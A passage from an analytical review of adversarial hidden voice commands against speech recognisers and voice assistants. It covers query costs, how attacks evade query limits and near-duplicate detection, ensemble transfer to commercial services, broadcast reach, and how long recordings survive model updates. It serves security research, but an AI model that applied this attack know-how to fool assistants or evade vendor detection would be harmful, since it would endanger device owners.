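Liu and colleagues estimated that 300,000 queries to Google's transcription service with a ten-second clip could cost up to $1,200, or $0.004 per query. The estimate was for an older search method that other researchers had tested only on the open-source DeepSpeech. At that price, making one sound costs $120 with Occam, at most $6 with TAINT, and $1.60 with ALIF if the sound is meant for playback.

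Published comparisons of query counts can mislead, because some counts cover one command and others cover a whole set. The table adjusts the counts so they can be compared directly.

| Method | Published count | What it covers | Queries for ten commands | Cost at $0.004 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | about 30,000 | one sound | about 300,000 | $1,200 |
| TAINT | up to 1,500 | one sound | up to 15,000 | up to $60 |
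| ALIF, playback | 400 | one sound | 4,000 | $16 |
| ALIF, over the line | about 35 | one of ten candidates | about 3,500 | $14 |
| *Devil's Whisper* | about 1,500 | training for ten commands | 1,500, plus tests | $6, plus tests |
| NI-Occam | 0 | any number of sounds | 0 | $0 |

*Devil's Whisper* uses 1,500 queries to train a model for ten commands, and more to test candidate sounds on the service. Cheng and colleagues count the 1,500 as the queries needed for a single sound, and on that basis claim that ALIF needs 73.3% fewer for playback and 97.7% fewer over the line. If *Devil's Whisper* needs fewer than 250 test queries per command, it uses fewer queries for all ten commands than ALIF would for playback of the same ten.

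The price dates from 2022, and Google may have changed it since. Transcription services also usually charge by the length of the audio, so the 25-second clips in *Devil's Whisper* would cost about $15 in total rather than $6. Neither correction matters much, because even if queries cost ten times as much, an ALIF recording for playback would cost only $16. At that price, Occam would be the only method in the table that is expensive for an individual, at $1,200 per sound.

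### Can vendors make queries harder to use?

One option is to hide the confidence scores that some services return with each transcript. Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary customers have little use for the scores. Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek already returned none in 2021, and Wu and colleagues noted in 2023 that other services were beginning to hide them too.

Hiding the scores stops any search that depends on them, but Occam, TAINT and ALIF need only the transcript. An attacker can also still train a stand-in model. *Devil's Whisper* used the scores to choose training clips, but an attacker can skip that step and keep every clip that the service transcribes correctly. Zheng and colleagues did this when they reproduced the attack on the three services without scores. About half of their sounds worked across those three services and Google's and Microsoft's, where they kept the step.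 In the original tests, the attack had worked for every command on Google's and Microsoft's services. The missing scores may explain some of the difference, but the services and the date had also changed.

Vendors can also limit the number of queries. If a service allowed each customer 100 a day, one Occam sound would take 300 days, one TAINT sound up to 15 days, and KENKU about a day. Collecting the training clips for a stand-in would also take 15 days, but the clips would cover ten commands, and the attacker could then optimise any number of sounds, querying the service only to test the results. An attacker with several accounts would wait less. The same limit would make the service unusable for a call centre that transcribes thousands of conversations. A limit that businesses would accept is therefore unlikely to stop any but the least efficient searches.

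Looking for near-duplicate requests targets these attacks more precisely, because Occam and TAINT submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one clip, which few honest customers would do. Liu and colleagues warn that such requests can set off a provider's intrusion detection. But they report 200 successful sounds, one for each combination of ten commands, five video-call programs and four transcription services, at up to 1,500 queries each. That is up to 300,000 queries to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and intrusion detection does not seem to have stopped them.

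An attack that uses a stand-in model is harder for such a detector to spot. The training clips repeat ten phrases, but they vary in voice, speed and noise, much like the requests of a developer testing a voice-controlled product. The later test queries do resemble one another, so Chen and colleagues kept them few, citing both suspicion and cost. Their program submitted candidates only occasionally, and more often once some of the command's words began to appear in the transcript.

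A vendor can go further and not sell its recogniser at all. Chen and colleagues could find no public transcription service from Apple, so they could not train a stand-in for Siri. They tried seven sounds made for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and in January 2019 all seven worked on Siri, though not for long. Keeping a recogniser private deprives attackers of easy feedback, but sounds made for other companies' products can still work on it.

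### Where the real costs lie

Computing is affordable too. Chen and colleagues used a server with four Nvidia Tesla K40m graphics cards, and Wu and colleagues reported that training a stand-in model takes around five hours. Earlier methods of hiding a command in a song took more than half an hour per sound on a modern graphics card. KENKU takes at most a sixtieth of that time on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming card. TAINT made two sounds on a smaller card in six to seven minutes each, most of it spent waiting for Google's answers. It was this quick because a local model imitated the effects of Zoom, so queries didn't have to wait for a two- or three-second clip to pass through a real call.

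People already have most of the test equipment at home. Besides the assistants, Chen and colleagues used a few phones and laptops, small loudspeakers and a sound level meter. Liu and colleagues used much the same, with a soundbar as one of the loudspeakers.

Testing is slow but inexpensive. Chen and colleagues played recordings 1,170 times in their main tests on the four assistants. If each play took half a minute, including the wait for a response, the tests took nearly ten hours. The training queries for those recordings cost a few dollars per service. A vendor's update may force the attacker to repeat some of the testing.

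Many attempts also fail before anyone plays the audio. When Chen and colleagues tried to hide each of four commands in 100 popular songs, 56 to 60 songs worked for each command, and listeners could notice the command in some of those. Cheng and colleagues could not make good samples against Google's service. Trying all fourteen of their playback settings for one command would take 5,600 queries and cost about $22, although a later attacker could start with one of the two settings that worked best on assistants.

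The cost of expertise is harder to estimate. Each of these five papers has seven to nine authors, who still did much of the work by hand. Chen and colleagues had to find similar-sounding substitutes for words missing from the local models' dictionaries, and listened to the results to pick suitable songs. Liu and colleagues say much of their work adjusting volume, timing and background sound was manual and "labor-intensive". However, the code for *Devil's Whisper*, TAINT and ALIF has been published, so someone with machine learning experience could start from a working program, though they would still have to adapt it to current services and devices.

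Money has not been the main obstacle to making a hidden command since at least 2020. An attacker can buy enough queries to make several recordings for the price of a meal. Finding one that works on a real device takes skill and many hours of testing, and cheap queries don't make that recording more reliable in a stranger's home. The economics would change if one recording worked in many homes, because the attacker would have to do the work only once.

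## Whether one recording can reach many devices

A hidden command works at scale if one recording produces the intended action on many devices that the attacker has never tested. Succeeding on several products in a laboratory is easier, because researchers can make a separate recording for each product, wake it by hand and put the loudspeaker beside it.

A hidden command works in a stranger's home only if five conditions hold. The sound must survive being broadcast or posted to a video site, which usually compresses the audio. A device must be close enough to the loudspeaker, and it must accept the wake word. Its recogniser must transcribe the disguised sound as the command the attacker intended, and the assistant must then allow the action. The wake word limits each command to one vendor's devices, since an Echo does not respond to "Okay Google". An attacker could string together commands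 for several assistants, but the recording would be longer and easier to notice.

### What broadcasts have shown

Television broadcasts of plain speech have met all five conditions. In September 2017, five months after the Burger King advertisement, characters in an episode of the cartoon South Park spoke commands to voice assistants, and some viewers' devices responded. Neither case gives a success rate, because there is no reliable public count of the devices that responded.

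With a hidden command, the recogniser is the most uncertain of the five conditions, because disguised speech is harder to recognise than plain speech.

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs by optimising them against the open-source recogniser Kaldi, and reported that the songs could spread through YouTube and by radio. The commands succeeded against Kaldi 100% of the time when the audio was fed in directly and up to 96% of the time when it was played over the air, although Zheng and colleagues describe the playback tests as very limited and heavily dependent on the loudspeakers, recording devices and room. The distribution tests suggest that a hidden command can survive compression or a radio link, but they don't show whether the song will fool the recogniser on the receiving device.

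### The dispute over transfer

The main disagreement in this field is whether a sound made to fool one recogniser will also fool another. In *The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested this under conditions close to ideal for transfer. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values. They picked 98 clips that all the copies transcribed correctly, and used Carlini and Wagner's method to make one copy transcribe them as eleven other phrases. Then they gave the 17,243 resulting sounds to the other copies. The target phrase never appeared, even among the ten most likely transcriptions.

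Using the same random seed did not help, because graphics cards introduce small random differences during training that still give the two networks different decision boundaries. Abdullah and colleagues also tried an attack method that pushes sounds further past the boundary. It produced about 240,000 sounds that the original copy transcribed as the target phrase with more than 90% confidence, but none of those transferred either.

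The sounds transferred to another model only when the task was almost trivial. The target was the transcription that the recogniser already ranked second most likely, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", rather than a phrase like "open the door". With these targets, 6.5% of the quieter sounds and 40% of the louder ones transferred. With the third most likely transcription, 3.0% and 31% did. The louder sounds crossed the first model's boundary by a larger margin, so they were more likely to cross the other model's boundary as well.

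The test is limited because its many sounds all come from the same 98 clips and one type of recogniser. But if sounds made for one copy of DeepSpeech don't work on a near-identical copy, they probably wouldn't work on Alexa either.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless reported that kind of success in their 2021 survey. They used the same basic method against an early version of DeepSpeech, but also optimised the sounds to withstand random noise and confined the changes to the frequencies that matter most for speech. They hid each of ten phrases in a two-second clip of a song and saved up to 150 versions of each sound during optimisation. For five of the ten phrases, some versions also worked on Microsoft's commercial speech service.

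Across those five phrases, 439 versions fooled the original DeepSpeech, and 325 of them (74%) also fooled Microsoft's service. That figure is generous because the researchers counted a version as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcriptions, whereas an assistant would normally act on the top one. It also rests on successive stages of just five sounds, which amount to far fewer than 439 independent tests. On Microsoft's public web page, 244 of the 439 versions worked. For the other five phrases, the recognisers transcribed only fragments, such as "bluetooth" from a command to connect it.

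Of 92 versions of the command "turn off the light", 87 worked on Microsoft's service, but none worked on two later versions of DeepSpeech. If transfer depended mainly on how similar two recognisers are, we would expect the opposite. Chen and colleagues argue that the robustness of the disguised speech matters more than this similarity, and that the sounds in the 2020 experiments were too closely fitted to one model.

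A sound can fit one model too closely in its timing. Chen and colleagues give the example of a recogniser that accepts the word "weather" squeezed into about 120 milliseconds, faster than a person can say it. Another recogniser may divide the sound differently and detect nothing. Chen and colleagues' two-second clips transferred better than clips of other lengths, and the timing of their words was closer to that of synthetic speech.

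The two groups' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Chen and colleagues' alterations were only about 4 to 12 decibels weaker than the music, while those Carlini and Wagner made in 2018 were on average 31 decibels weaker than the speech. Chen and colleagues also tried to keep the sounds from depending on one model. Abdullah and colleagues tested existing methods without that step, and their second experiment shows that high confidence on the original model does not make up for omitting it. One model can assign high confidence to a sound because of a quirk that no other model shares.

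### Ensemble attacks on commercial services

If a sound fails to transfer because it fits one model too closely, an attacker can optimise it against several models at once. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, using DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Google's Lingvo. One version of their attack follows the gradient of a randomly chosen model at each optimisation step, and the other follows a weighted average of all three. With each version they made 20 sounds, which hid four commands in four-second clips of music. They submitted these to the speech services of Alibaba, iFlytek and Baidu as audio files, without playing them through a speaker.

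| Sounds that worked, by method | Alibaba | iFlytek | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingvo alone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSpeech alone | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| Kaldi alone (*CommanderSong*) | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All three, one chosen at random | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All three, weighted average | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

On these three services, the random version succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts (68%), compared with 14 of 60 (23%) for *CommanderSong*. This settles part of the dispute. Sounds made on a single recogniser usually fail on others, as Abdullah and colleagues found, but this failure is not inherent to speech recognition, and an attacker can overcome much of it without access to the target model.

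In 2018, the songs from *CommanderSong* worked on iFlytek but not on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suggested that this was because iFlytek had built its product by adjusting the same Kaldi model that the attackers used. Guo and colleagues tested *CommanderSong* on two further services, Tencent's and Microsoft's. iFlytek was still the most vulnerable of the five services, with 8 successes in 20 compared with an average of 3.5 for the other four. This fits the suggested explanation but does not prove it.

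The table doesn't show how many of the 20 sounds worked on all three services, which is the most important number for reach. If the researchers sent the same 20 files to each service, the random version failed on 6 with Alibaba, 8 with iFlytek and 5 with Baidu, or 19 failures in total. If every failure involved a different sound, only one sound worked everywhere. If the sounds that failed on Alibaba and Baidu were all among the 8 that failed on iFlytek, 12 worked everywhere. An average success rate of 68% per service is therefore consistent with between 5% and 60% of the sounds working on all three.

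Guo and colleagues also describe why transfer is harder for speech than for images. An attack on an image classifier has to change only one label, but a command consists of many speech sounds, and the attack has to change how both recognisers classify each one. If each of ten speech sounds in a phrase independently had a 90% chance of transferring, the whole phrase would transfer only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

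Some of their earlier experiments show that sounds that transfer better can be harder to conceal. Working with Kaldi alone and a single command, they added random noise during the optimisation to make the sounds more robust. Without noise, only 1 or 2 of 20 sounds worked on each service, and listeners could hear almost no change. With a great deal of noise, 11 or 12 of 20 worked, but the noise completely covered the music. Randomly blanking out parts of the sound at each step worked about as well, with 11 to 13 successes. The researchers submitted successive versions of each sound during the optimisation and counted a success if any version worked, whereas an attacker who broadcasts a sound has to choose one version for everyone.

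### One set of sounds, five assistants

None of the ensemble tests involved a loudspeaker or an assistant. Zheng and colleagues tested their query-free attack, NI-Occam, in conditions closer to those a broadcaster would face. They optimised sounds for ten commands on a local copy of Kaldi and played them to five assistants in a quiet laboratory, from a portable loudspeaker about 15 centimetres away. Within the three plays allowed, sounds for six of the ten commands worked on each of Siri, Cortana and iFlytek's assistant, and sounds for four worked on each of Google Assistant and a first-generation Amazon Echo.

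These are real products from several companies, and the attackers made the sounds without using any of them. The successes can't all be due to a shared ancestor of the kind Abdullah and colleagues suspected at iFlytek, because Siri and Cortana did equally well. The successes total 26 out of 50, so the average command worked on 2.6 of the five assistants, and at least one command must have worked on three or more. At most four commands can have worked on all five.

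The researchers first buried the original sound under heavy random noise, then reduced the noise as the optimisation went on. This forced the optimisation to rebuild the parts of natural speech that a recogniser relies on most, which different recognisers are likely to have in common. For comparison, the researchers mixed an ordinary spoken command into the original sound, with the command louder relative to that sound than NI-Occam's alterations were. The mixed command worked in only 10 of 50 cases, and every volunteer heard somebody talking.

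In a noisy café, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres away, the success rate fell from 40% to 20% on the Echo and from 60% to 20% on Siri. Zheng and colleagues say the attack fails at long distances or in very noisy places. A television is usually metres away from a smart speaker, so their results are much stronger evidence that one recording can work on different products than that it can work when played from a television in a living room.

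The tests on assistants date from 2021 or earlier, and the ensemble results date from 2023. Siri was tested on version 13.6.1 of Apple's software. Transferring an attack between the audio language models in some newer assistants is a separate problem, because those models process sound differently.

### Why distorted speech crosses models more easily

A year before *The Faults in our ASRs*, some of the same researchers built hidden commands that transferred easily between recognisers. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) described four ways to distort speech so that people could not understand it but machines could still recognise it. The distortions succeeded against all 12 models tested, seven of which were commercial.

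Like the distorted commands of 2016, these sounds exploit feature extraction. For each frequency in a short frame of audio, a typical recogniser first calculates two numbers, a and b, and then keeps only their combined size:

magnitude = √(a² + b²).

A frequency component with real part 3 and imaginary part 4 has a magnitude of 5, as does one with real part 5 and imaginary part 0. The two differ in phase, the wave's position in its cycle, which the recogniser discards. Distorting the phase can therefore make a command hard for people to understand while the recogniser still transcribes it correctly.

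Distorted speech gives a network almost the same features as an ordinary spoken command, so the network transcribes it correctly. The attack therefore doesn't depend on pushing the network across a decision boundary, which differs from one network to the next. Most recognisers of the time used similar feature extraction, designed by engineers rather than learned from data, so one distorted command could work on many of them. According to Abdullah and colleagues, making such a sound takes fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds. Recognisers that learn features from the raw waveform may respond differently.

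The drawback is still the audible noise. Abdullah and colleagues wrote that, as of 2020, nobody had used this approach to hide a chosen command inside audio that sounds normal.

The methods that cross between recognisers thus tend to rely on louder changes or on features of real speech, and people can often hear both. Zheng and colleagues tested sounds made by Occam, their query-based attack, on 30 volunteers. When the original sound was 16 decibels stronger than the alteration, volunteers heard talking in 26% of cases and recognised most of the command in 3%. When the difference was 8 decibels, those figures rose to 85% and 31%. For NI-Occam's successful sounds, the difference averaged a little under 10 decibels, but volunteers could recognise only 6.4% of them after one hearing, compared with 26% of Occam's sounds at 10 decibels.

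### An illustration with a million devices

Nobody has measured how many homes a hidden command would reach, but a rough calculation shows how the five conditions combine. Suppose a broadcast plays once in homes that together contain a million devices of the brand the attacker targets.

| Condition | Assumed chance | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The sound survives distribution | 50% | Invented |
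| The device is in range | 80% | Invented |
| The device accepts the wake word | 50% | Invented |
| The recogniser transcribes the command | 15% | Rough estimate per play from the ALIF tests on an Echo |
| The assistant allows the action | 50% | Invented |

Multiplying the chances gives

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.015.

This is 1.5% of devices, or 15,000 in a million. An attack with that success rate would be of little use to a burglar who wants to open one particular door, but it could still matter if it reached a million devices. An attacker who made a dollar from each device that carried out the command would collect $15,000. The queries used to make the recording might have cost less than $20, though broadcasting it could cost far more.

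Only the 15% has any experimental basis. NI-Occam reports four successes in ten within three plays on the Echo, which is about 16% per play if every play has the same chance of working. But that result came from a loudspeaker 15 centimetres away in a quiet room. The café result for the same device gives about 7% by the same calculation, which would cut the total to roughly 7,000 devices. The 50% for allowing the action depends entirely on the command. Nearly any speaker can play music, but unlocking a door requires a compatible lock that has the name used in the recording. Some devices also check who is speaking.

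The calculation is also unreliable because it multiplies the chances as though the conditions were independent. A smart speaker in a quiet room near the television is more likely both to accept the wake word and to understand the command. The total would double to 30,000 if every device that could understand the command also accepted the wake word, and fall to zero if none of them did. Each figure should be the chance that a device meets a condition given that it has met all the previous ones, but no published test measures that for a whole attack.

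Other conditions affect every device at once. Compression by a broadcaster either destroys the command for all listeners or leaves it intact for all. If that is what the 50% means, the attack reaches 30,000 devices half the time and none the other half, and 15,000 is only the average. Recognition may also succeed or fail on all devices together, because devices of one brand often share the same software in the vendor's cloud. If the 15% is likewise the chance that the recording works on that software at all, the attack has a 7.5% chance of reaching 200,000 devices and a 92.5% chance of reaching none, which still averages 15,000.

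An attacker can test a recording in advance under the conditions that all targets share, by uploading it to a video site, playing it back to a device they own, and discarding it if it fails. They can't test it in strangers' living rooms, but testing makes it less likely to fail on every device.

An attack that reaches more homes is also easier to detect. If one person in each of a million homes heard the sound and 6.4% recognised the command, as in the NI-Occam listening test, 64,000 people would notice it, more than four times the 15,000 devices that obeyed. The volunteers in that test were listening closely for speech, so real viewers would probably notice less, but even 1% would be 10,000 people. The vendor could then block the recording, as Google did with the Burger King advertisement. If Amazon's fingerprinting stopped 80 to 90% of devices, as the company has claimed, only 1,500 to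 3,000 of the 15,000 would respond.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

No one appears to have publicly documented a malicious use of hidden commands against household assistants. The known broadcast incidents involved plain speech, and the hidden commands came from researchers testing their own equipment or accounts.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. An owner whose speaker suddenly starts playing music will probably assume that it misheard something, as assistants often do. To prove an attack, the owner would need a recording of the sound and would have to show that a song or a burst of noise contained an instruction. Vendors can investigate more easily because their servers receive the audio, but they have little reason to publish what they find.

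The lack of public reports is somewhat more informative about large broadcast attacks than about small ones. A successful broadcast attack would probably have become public, because thousands of devices doing the same unrequested thing at once would be hard to miss, and anyone could replay the programme to find the cause. A failed broadcast attack might have gone unreported, as might a recording played to a single household from a neighbour's window.

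## What a model update does to existing hidden commands

A recording that works on many devices because they share a vendor's cloud software can stop working on all of them on the same day. Vendors retrain their recognisers for ordinary reasons, such as to handle new words, unfamiliar accents or noisy kitchens, and outsiders seldom know when. In October 2019, Chen and colleagues looked for version numbers for the transcription services they attacked in *Devil's Whisper* and found none. An attacker may therefore learn of an update only when a recording fails, and the failure doesn't show whether a slightly different recording would still work.

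### Why retraining breaks a recording

A real recogniser bases its decision on thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose a model measures two features of a sound, x₁ and x₂, computes the score

s = x₁ + x₂ − 2,

and outputs the attacker's command whenever s is above zero. The decision boundary is the line where x₁ + x₂ = 2. A harmless sound at (0.9, 1.0) scores −0.1. An attacker who wants the quietest possible change stops just past the boundary, at point A (1.05, 1.0), which scores 0.05. Another attacker makes a much larger change and ends at point B (2, 1.5), which scores 1.5.

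The vendor then retrains the model on ordinary speech, and the weights shift slightly:

s = 0.9x₁ + 1.05x₂ − 2.

| Sound | Position | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless original | (0.9, 1.0) | −0.1 | −0.14 |
| A | (1.05, 1.0) | 0.05 | −0.005 |
| B | (2, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.375 |
| Replacement for A | (1.1, 1.0) | 0.1 | 0.04 |

After the update, recording A fails and B still works. The update lowered B's score by more than A's (0.125 compared with 0.055), but B had a far larger margin. The replacement in the last row is very close to A and works, so the weakness is still there after the update.

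The example also shows why attackers don't make every recording like B. If distance from the harmless sound stands for the amplitude of the change, B's change is about eight times as large as A's, or 18 decibels louder. The change in A's replacement is only 2.5 decibels louder than A's. An attacker who can easily make new recordings may prefer to keep the change quiet and replace the recording when an update breaks it.

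In a real recogniser the boundary is curved, and how far it moves depends on the update. Fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights, usually changes a model less than retraining it from scratch. Retraining may break every recording, since *The Faults in our ASRs* found that attacks did not transfer between near-identical copies of DeepSpeech.

The hidden "turn off the light" commands in the 2021 survey failed on later releases of DeepSpeech, although most of them worked on Microsoft's service. This is close to a test of updates. An existing recording can be less likely to work on a later version of the same product than on a competitor's product.

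### Seven recordings that stopped working on Siri

The seven *Devil's Whisper* recordings that worked on Siri in January 2019 no longer worked effectively from July 2019. Chen and colleagues list this among the limitations of their attack and write that even a small update can disable a recording.

To find out what had changed, they also played Siri eight clips that simply mixed a synthetic spoken command with a song, and Siri recognised only one. They concluded that Apple might have changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it. If so, the attack recordings failed because of something more like a filter than a small shift in the decision boundary, and new recordings hidden in songs would probably fail too.

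The check is inconclusive because Chen and colleagues don't report how many of these plain mixtures Siri would have accepted in January. Siri may always have handled them badly, but it can't have rejected all speech mixed with music then, because it accepted the seven hidden commands, which were themselves speech in music. Something probably changed between January and July, but the evidence doesn't show whether it was the recogniser, a separate check or the playback conditions.

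An update can also help the attacker. The hidden request for music worked much better on a Google Home Mini in October 2019 than in July. A change at Google may be one reason, but the researchers had also changed their equipment.

Cheng and colleagues cite the Siri failures as evidence that older attacks are fragile. Seven recordings on one assistant show that an attack can stop working within six months, but not how often this happens.

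### Hiding the command inside a speech synthesiser

Cheng and colleagues designed ALIF partly to produce recordings that keep working after model updates. They start from the dimpled manifold model, a theory of adversarial examples in which real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. In this theory, training first brings the decision boundary close to that surface, then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training example falls on the correct side. Fine-tuning on new data, such as speech with background noise, reshapes the dimples. An altered song that depended on the old shape can then end up on the other side of the boundary and stop working.

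They therefore make their changes in a representation they believe is closer to the recogniser's decision. A speech synthesiser roughly reverses a recogniser's work. It converts text into linguistic features, a list of numbers for each letter that describes how to say it in context. It uses these features to produce a spectrogram, which shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time, and a component called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. A recogniser goes from sound to spectrogram to linguistic units to text. Cheng and colleagues argue that the linguistic stages of the two systems largely overlap.

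Write E for the linguistic features of the command T, d for the change to them, D for the step that produces the spectrogram and V for the vocoder. Leaving out some details, ALIF tries to

maximise ‖D(E + d) − D(E)‖², while R(V(D(E + d))) = T,

with a limit on the size of d. It makes the spectrogram as different as possible from that of clear speech, provided that the recogniser still returns the command. It also blurs the spectrogram to remove cues that help people understand speech, and keeps the distorted version about as long as the original.

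Cheng and colleagues say this puts the recording as far from the decision boundary as their constraints allow, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. ALIF starts with clear speech, which lies well inside the correct region, and distorts it while the transcript remains correct. Such a search can end close to the boundary, as Occam's does, unless the limit on d stops it early. The version of ALIF for playback also requires each sound to work with noise added, which should leave some margin, but the version in their ageing test doesn't. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the margin of either version, and couldn't have done so directly on closed commercial services.

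A simpler reason to expect distorted speech to last is that it still contains much of the spoken command, and vendors check every new model on spoken commands. An update that moved the boundary too close to ordinary speech would raise the word error rate, and the vendor would probably not release it. No similar check protects altered songs, because no customer needs the recogniser to hear a command in them.

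If that is the reason, an attacker gives up some concealment to make a command durable. In Cheng and colleagues' listening test, the five native English speakers got 55% of the words wrong, compared with 88% for the other 15 volunteers, so the native speakers still understood a good part of commands that were meant to be incomprehensible.

### The ageing test

To measure durability, Cheng and colleagues made between 50 and 100 working examples for each of four commercial transcription services on 1 October 2022. They retested the examples on 1 January 2023 and three more times by 16 January.

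| Service | 1 October 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 16 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 91.53% | 91.53% |
| iFLYTEK | 100% | 74.03% | 74.03% |
| Tencent | 100% | 94.12% | 94.12% |

The paper gives only percentages, but its sample sizes of 50 to 100 examples narrow down the counts. Azure's 91.53% must be 54 of 59, and iFLYTEK's 74.03% must be 57 of 77. Tencent's figure fits 48 of 51, 64 of 68 or 80 of 85. So 5 examples failed on Azure, 20 on iFLYTEK and 3 to 5 on Tencent.

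The researchers kept only examples that worked on the first day, so the success rate started at 100%. If a service transcribed the same audio slightly differently each time, some examples would fail later even without an update. In January, however, the rates were identical on four dates, which suggests that the services returned consistent transcripts and that something had changed on three of them since October.

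The identical rates, however, add little evidence of durability. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see when a vendor updated its service, and there may have been no updates in the first half of January. The best result in the table has the same problem, because Amazon's recogniser may have changed several times without breaking any of the examples, or it may not have changed.

The test also didn't compare ALIF with other methods. On average, 90% of the ALIF examples survived for three months on these services, but nobody made recordings with Occam, TAINT or the *Devil's Whisper* method on the same day and tested them on the same dates. The test therefore doesn't show that ALIF examples last longer than other hidden commands. If the vendors made only small changes that autumn, altered songs might have survived equally well. A comparison was affordable, since 50 TAINT sounds for one service would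 have cost at most $300 at the prices of the time.

All the tests fed audio files directly to the model. Playing a sound through a speaker reduces the same margin that helps it survive an update. Suppose a sound works only while its score is above 0, and it starts at 0.5. If an update lowers the score by 0.3 and the echoes in a room lower it by another 0.3, the sound would survive either change alone, but both together would leave it at −0.1. Survival rates for files therefore probably overstate how long recordings would keep working in a home.

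If each service kept losing the same proportion of working examples every quarter, 30% would still work after a year on iFLYTEK (0.7403⁴), 70% on Azure, 78% on Tencent and 100% on Amazon. Losses probably come in jumps, when a vendor replaces a model, so these figures are only a guide to what the results of a longer test might be.

### Old methods on newer products

In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) retested the distorted-command attacks of 2016 and 2019 after a longer interval. They made new recordings using the published methods and sent these as files to transcription services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They then played them to a Google Home, an Amazon Echo, Siri, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana from a loudspeaker half a metre away, at about 75 decibels. They tried each method ten times on each target.

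| Distortion | Files sent to three services | Played to five assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from speech features (2016) | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Short stretches reversed in time (2019) | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| Speech sped up (2019) | 17 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Reversed and sped up | 6 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Phases changed at random (2019) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

None of the recordings worked on Siri or Bixby. Wang and colleagues attribute the attacks' decline mainly to steady improvement in the recognisers, and also mention losses during playback. For the services, at least, their own results don't fit a general decline. A method from 2016 still produced the right transcript in 93% of attempts on three commercial services about seven years later. Those services had presumably changed many times, and whatever happened to the recordings from 2016, the weakness behind them was still there. (Wang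 and colleagues add that people may be able to make out some of these commands, so the sounds may have worked partly because they were still fairly clear speech.)

The attacks worked much less often on the assistants. The same 2016 method succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts on Google's transcription service but only 1 of 10 on a Google Home. The recordings may have failed on the speaker because of playback, or because the two products used different recognisers. An improved recogniser is a less obvious explanation, because if Google had fixed the weakness in a recogniser that both products shared, the files would have failed on the transcription service too. The results don't include ordinary speech played at the same distance, which would have shown how much playback across the room reduced recognition.

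The results for wake phrases are a better hint that the products had changed. In 2016, phones running Google's recogniser almost always accepted a distorted "OK Google", but Wang and colleagues report that none of the models accurately recognised any of their distorted wake phrases.

But a rebuilt attack can fail because the copy is worse than the original, as may have happened with the random phase changes. Wang and colleagues scored their recordings with a standard measure of how intelligible distorted speech is, on which clear speech scores close to 1. The 2016 method scored 0.57 and time reversal 0.42, but the phase changes scored only 0.06. The phase-changed recordings failed on all eight targets, including services that easily transcribed reversed speech. Wang and colleagues may have distorted them too much. They seem to have used one strength for every phrase, whereas the 2019 team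 adjusted its distortions using feedback from the target.

The retest therefore can't separate the effect of updates from failed replication. To do that, the researchers would have needed the original audio files. If an original file had failed and a newly made one had worked, that would have shown that the product had changed but was still vulnerable. If both had failed, a real fix would have been the more likely explanation, provided that the assistant still recognized ordinary speech.

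### The price of keeping up

An attacker who wants lasting access has to replace recordings as they fail. Suppose they want ten commands to work on each of four recognisers, every vendor updates its recogniser monthly, and every update breaks every recording. If a replacement takes 1,500 queries and costs $6, the annual bill for queries is

$6 × 10 commands × 4 recognisers × 12 updates = $2,880.

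The monthly schedule is an assumption, since vendors don't publish one. The yearly cost depends more on the attack method than on the exact schedule. At the same prices, Occam would cost $57,600 a year, and ALIF's playback version $768. Training a stand-in model for ten commands at once, as in *Devil's Whisper*, would cost $288 plus the test queries.

In the ALIF ageing test, about 10% of examples failed in three months, averaged over the four services, so assuming that every update breaks every recording also overstates the attacker's losses. At that rate, an attacker with 40 recordings would need to replace about 16 a year. At roughly $1.40 each for attacks over the line, the replacements would cost about $23.

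Replacement recordings may need fewer queries than the originals because the attacker doesn't have to start from scratch. In the toy example, A needed to move only 0.05 to work again. Chen and colleagues suggested fine-tuning their existing local model after an update to capture what had changed, but left this to future research. Cheng and colleagues instead expected that an attacker who has to start from scratch can pay double the original cost or more.

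Labour could easily cost more than the queries. Testing 40 recordings 30 times each, at half a minute per play, takes ten hours. Repeating this after every monthly update would take 120 hours a year, or $3,600 at an assumed $30 an hour. The attacker would also have to notice each failure, adjust the new recordings and check that people still can't hear the commands. Unlike someone targeting a single household, a team that attacks many homes can spread this work over all of them.

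Many attackers wouldn't need to renew their recordings. The highest loss in the ageing test, 26% on iFLYTEK over three months, comes to only about 2% a week if spread evenly. Someone who tests a recording on their own device and plays it to the victim's device a few days later therefore faces little risk from updates. The main risk is that the two devices run different versions, for instance during a gradual rollout.

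Vendors gain little from updating more often. Two updates a month instead of one would raise the attacker's cost from $2,880 to $5,760, but would also double the vendor's work of testing and releasing models. The attacker's cost would rise much more if an update made replacement commands hard to find, which is the aim of deliberately training models against attacks.

### Updates that create a weakness

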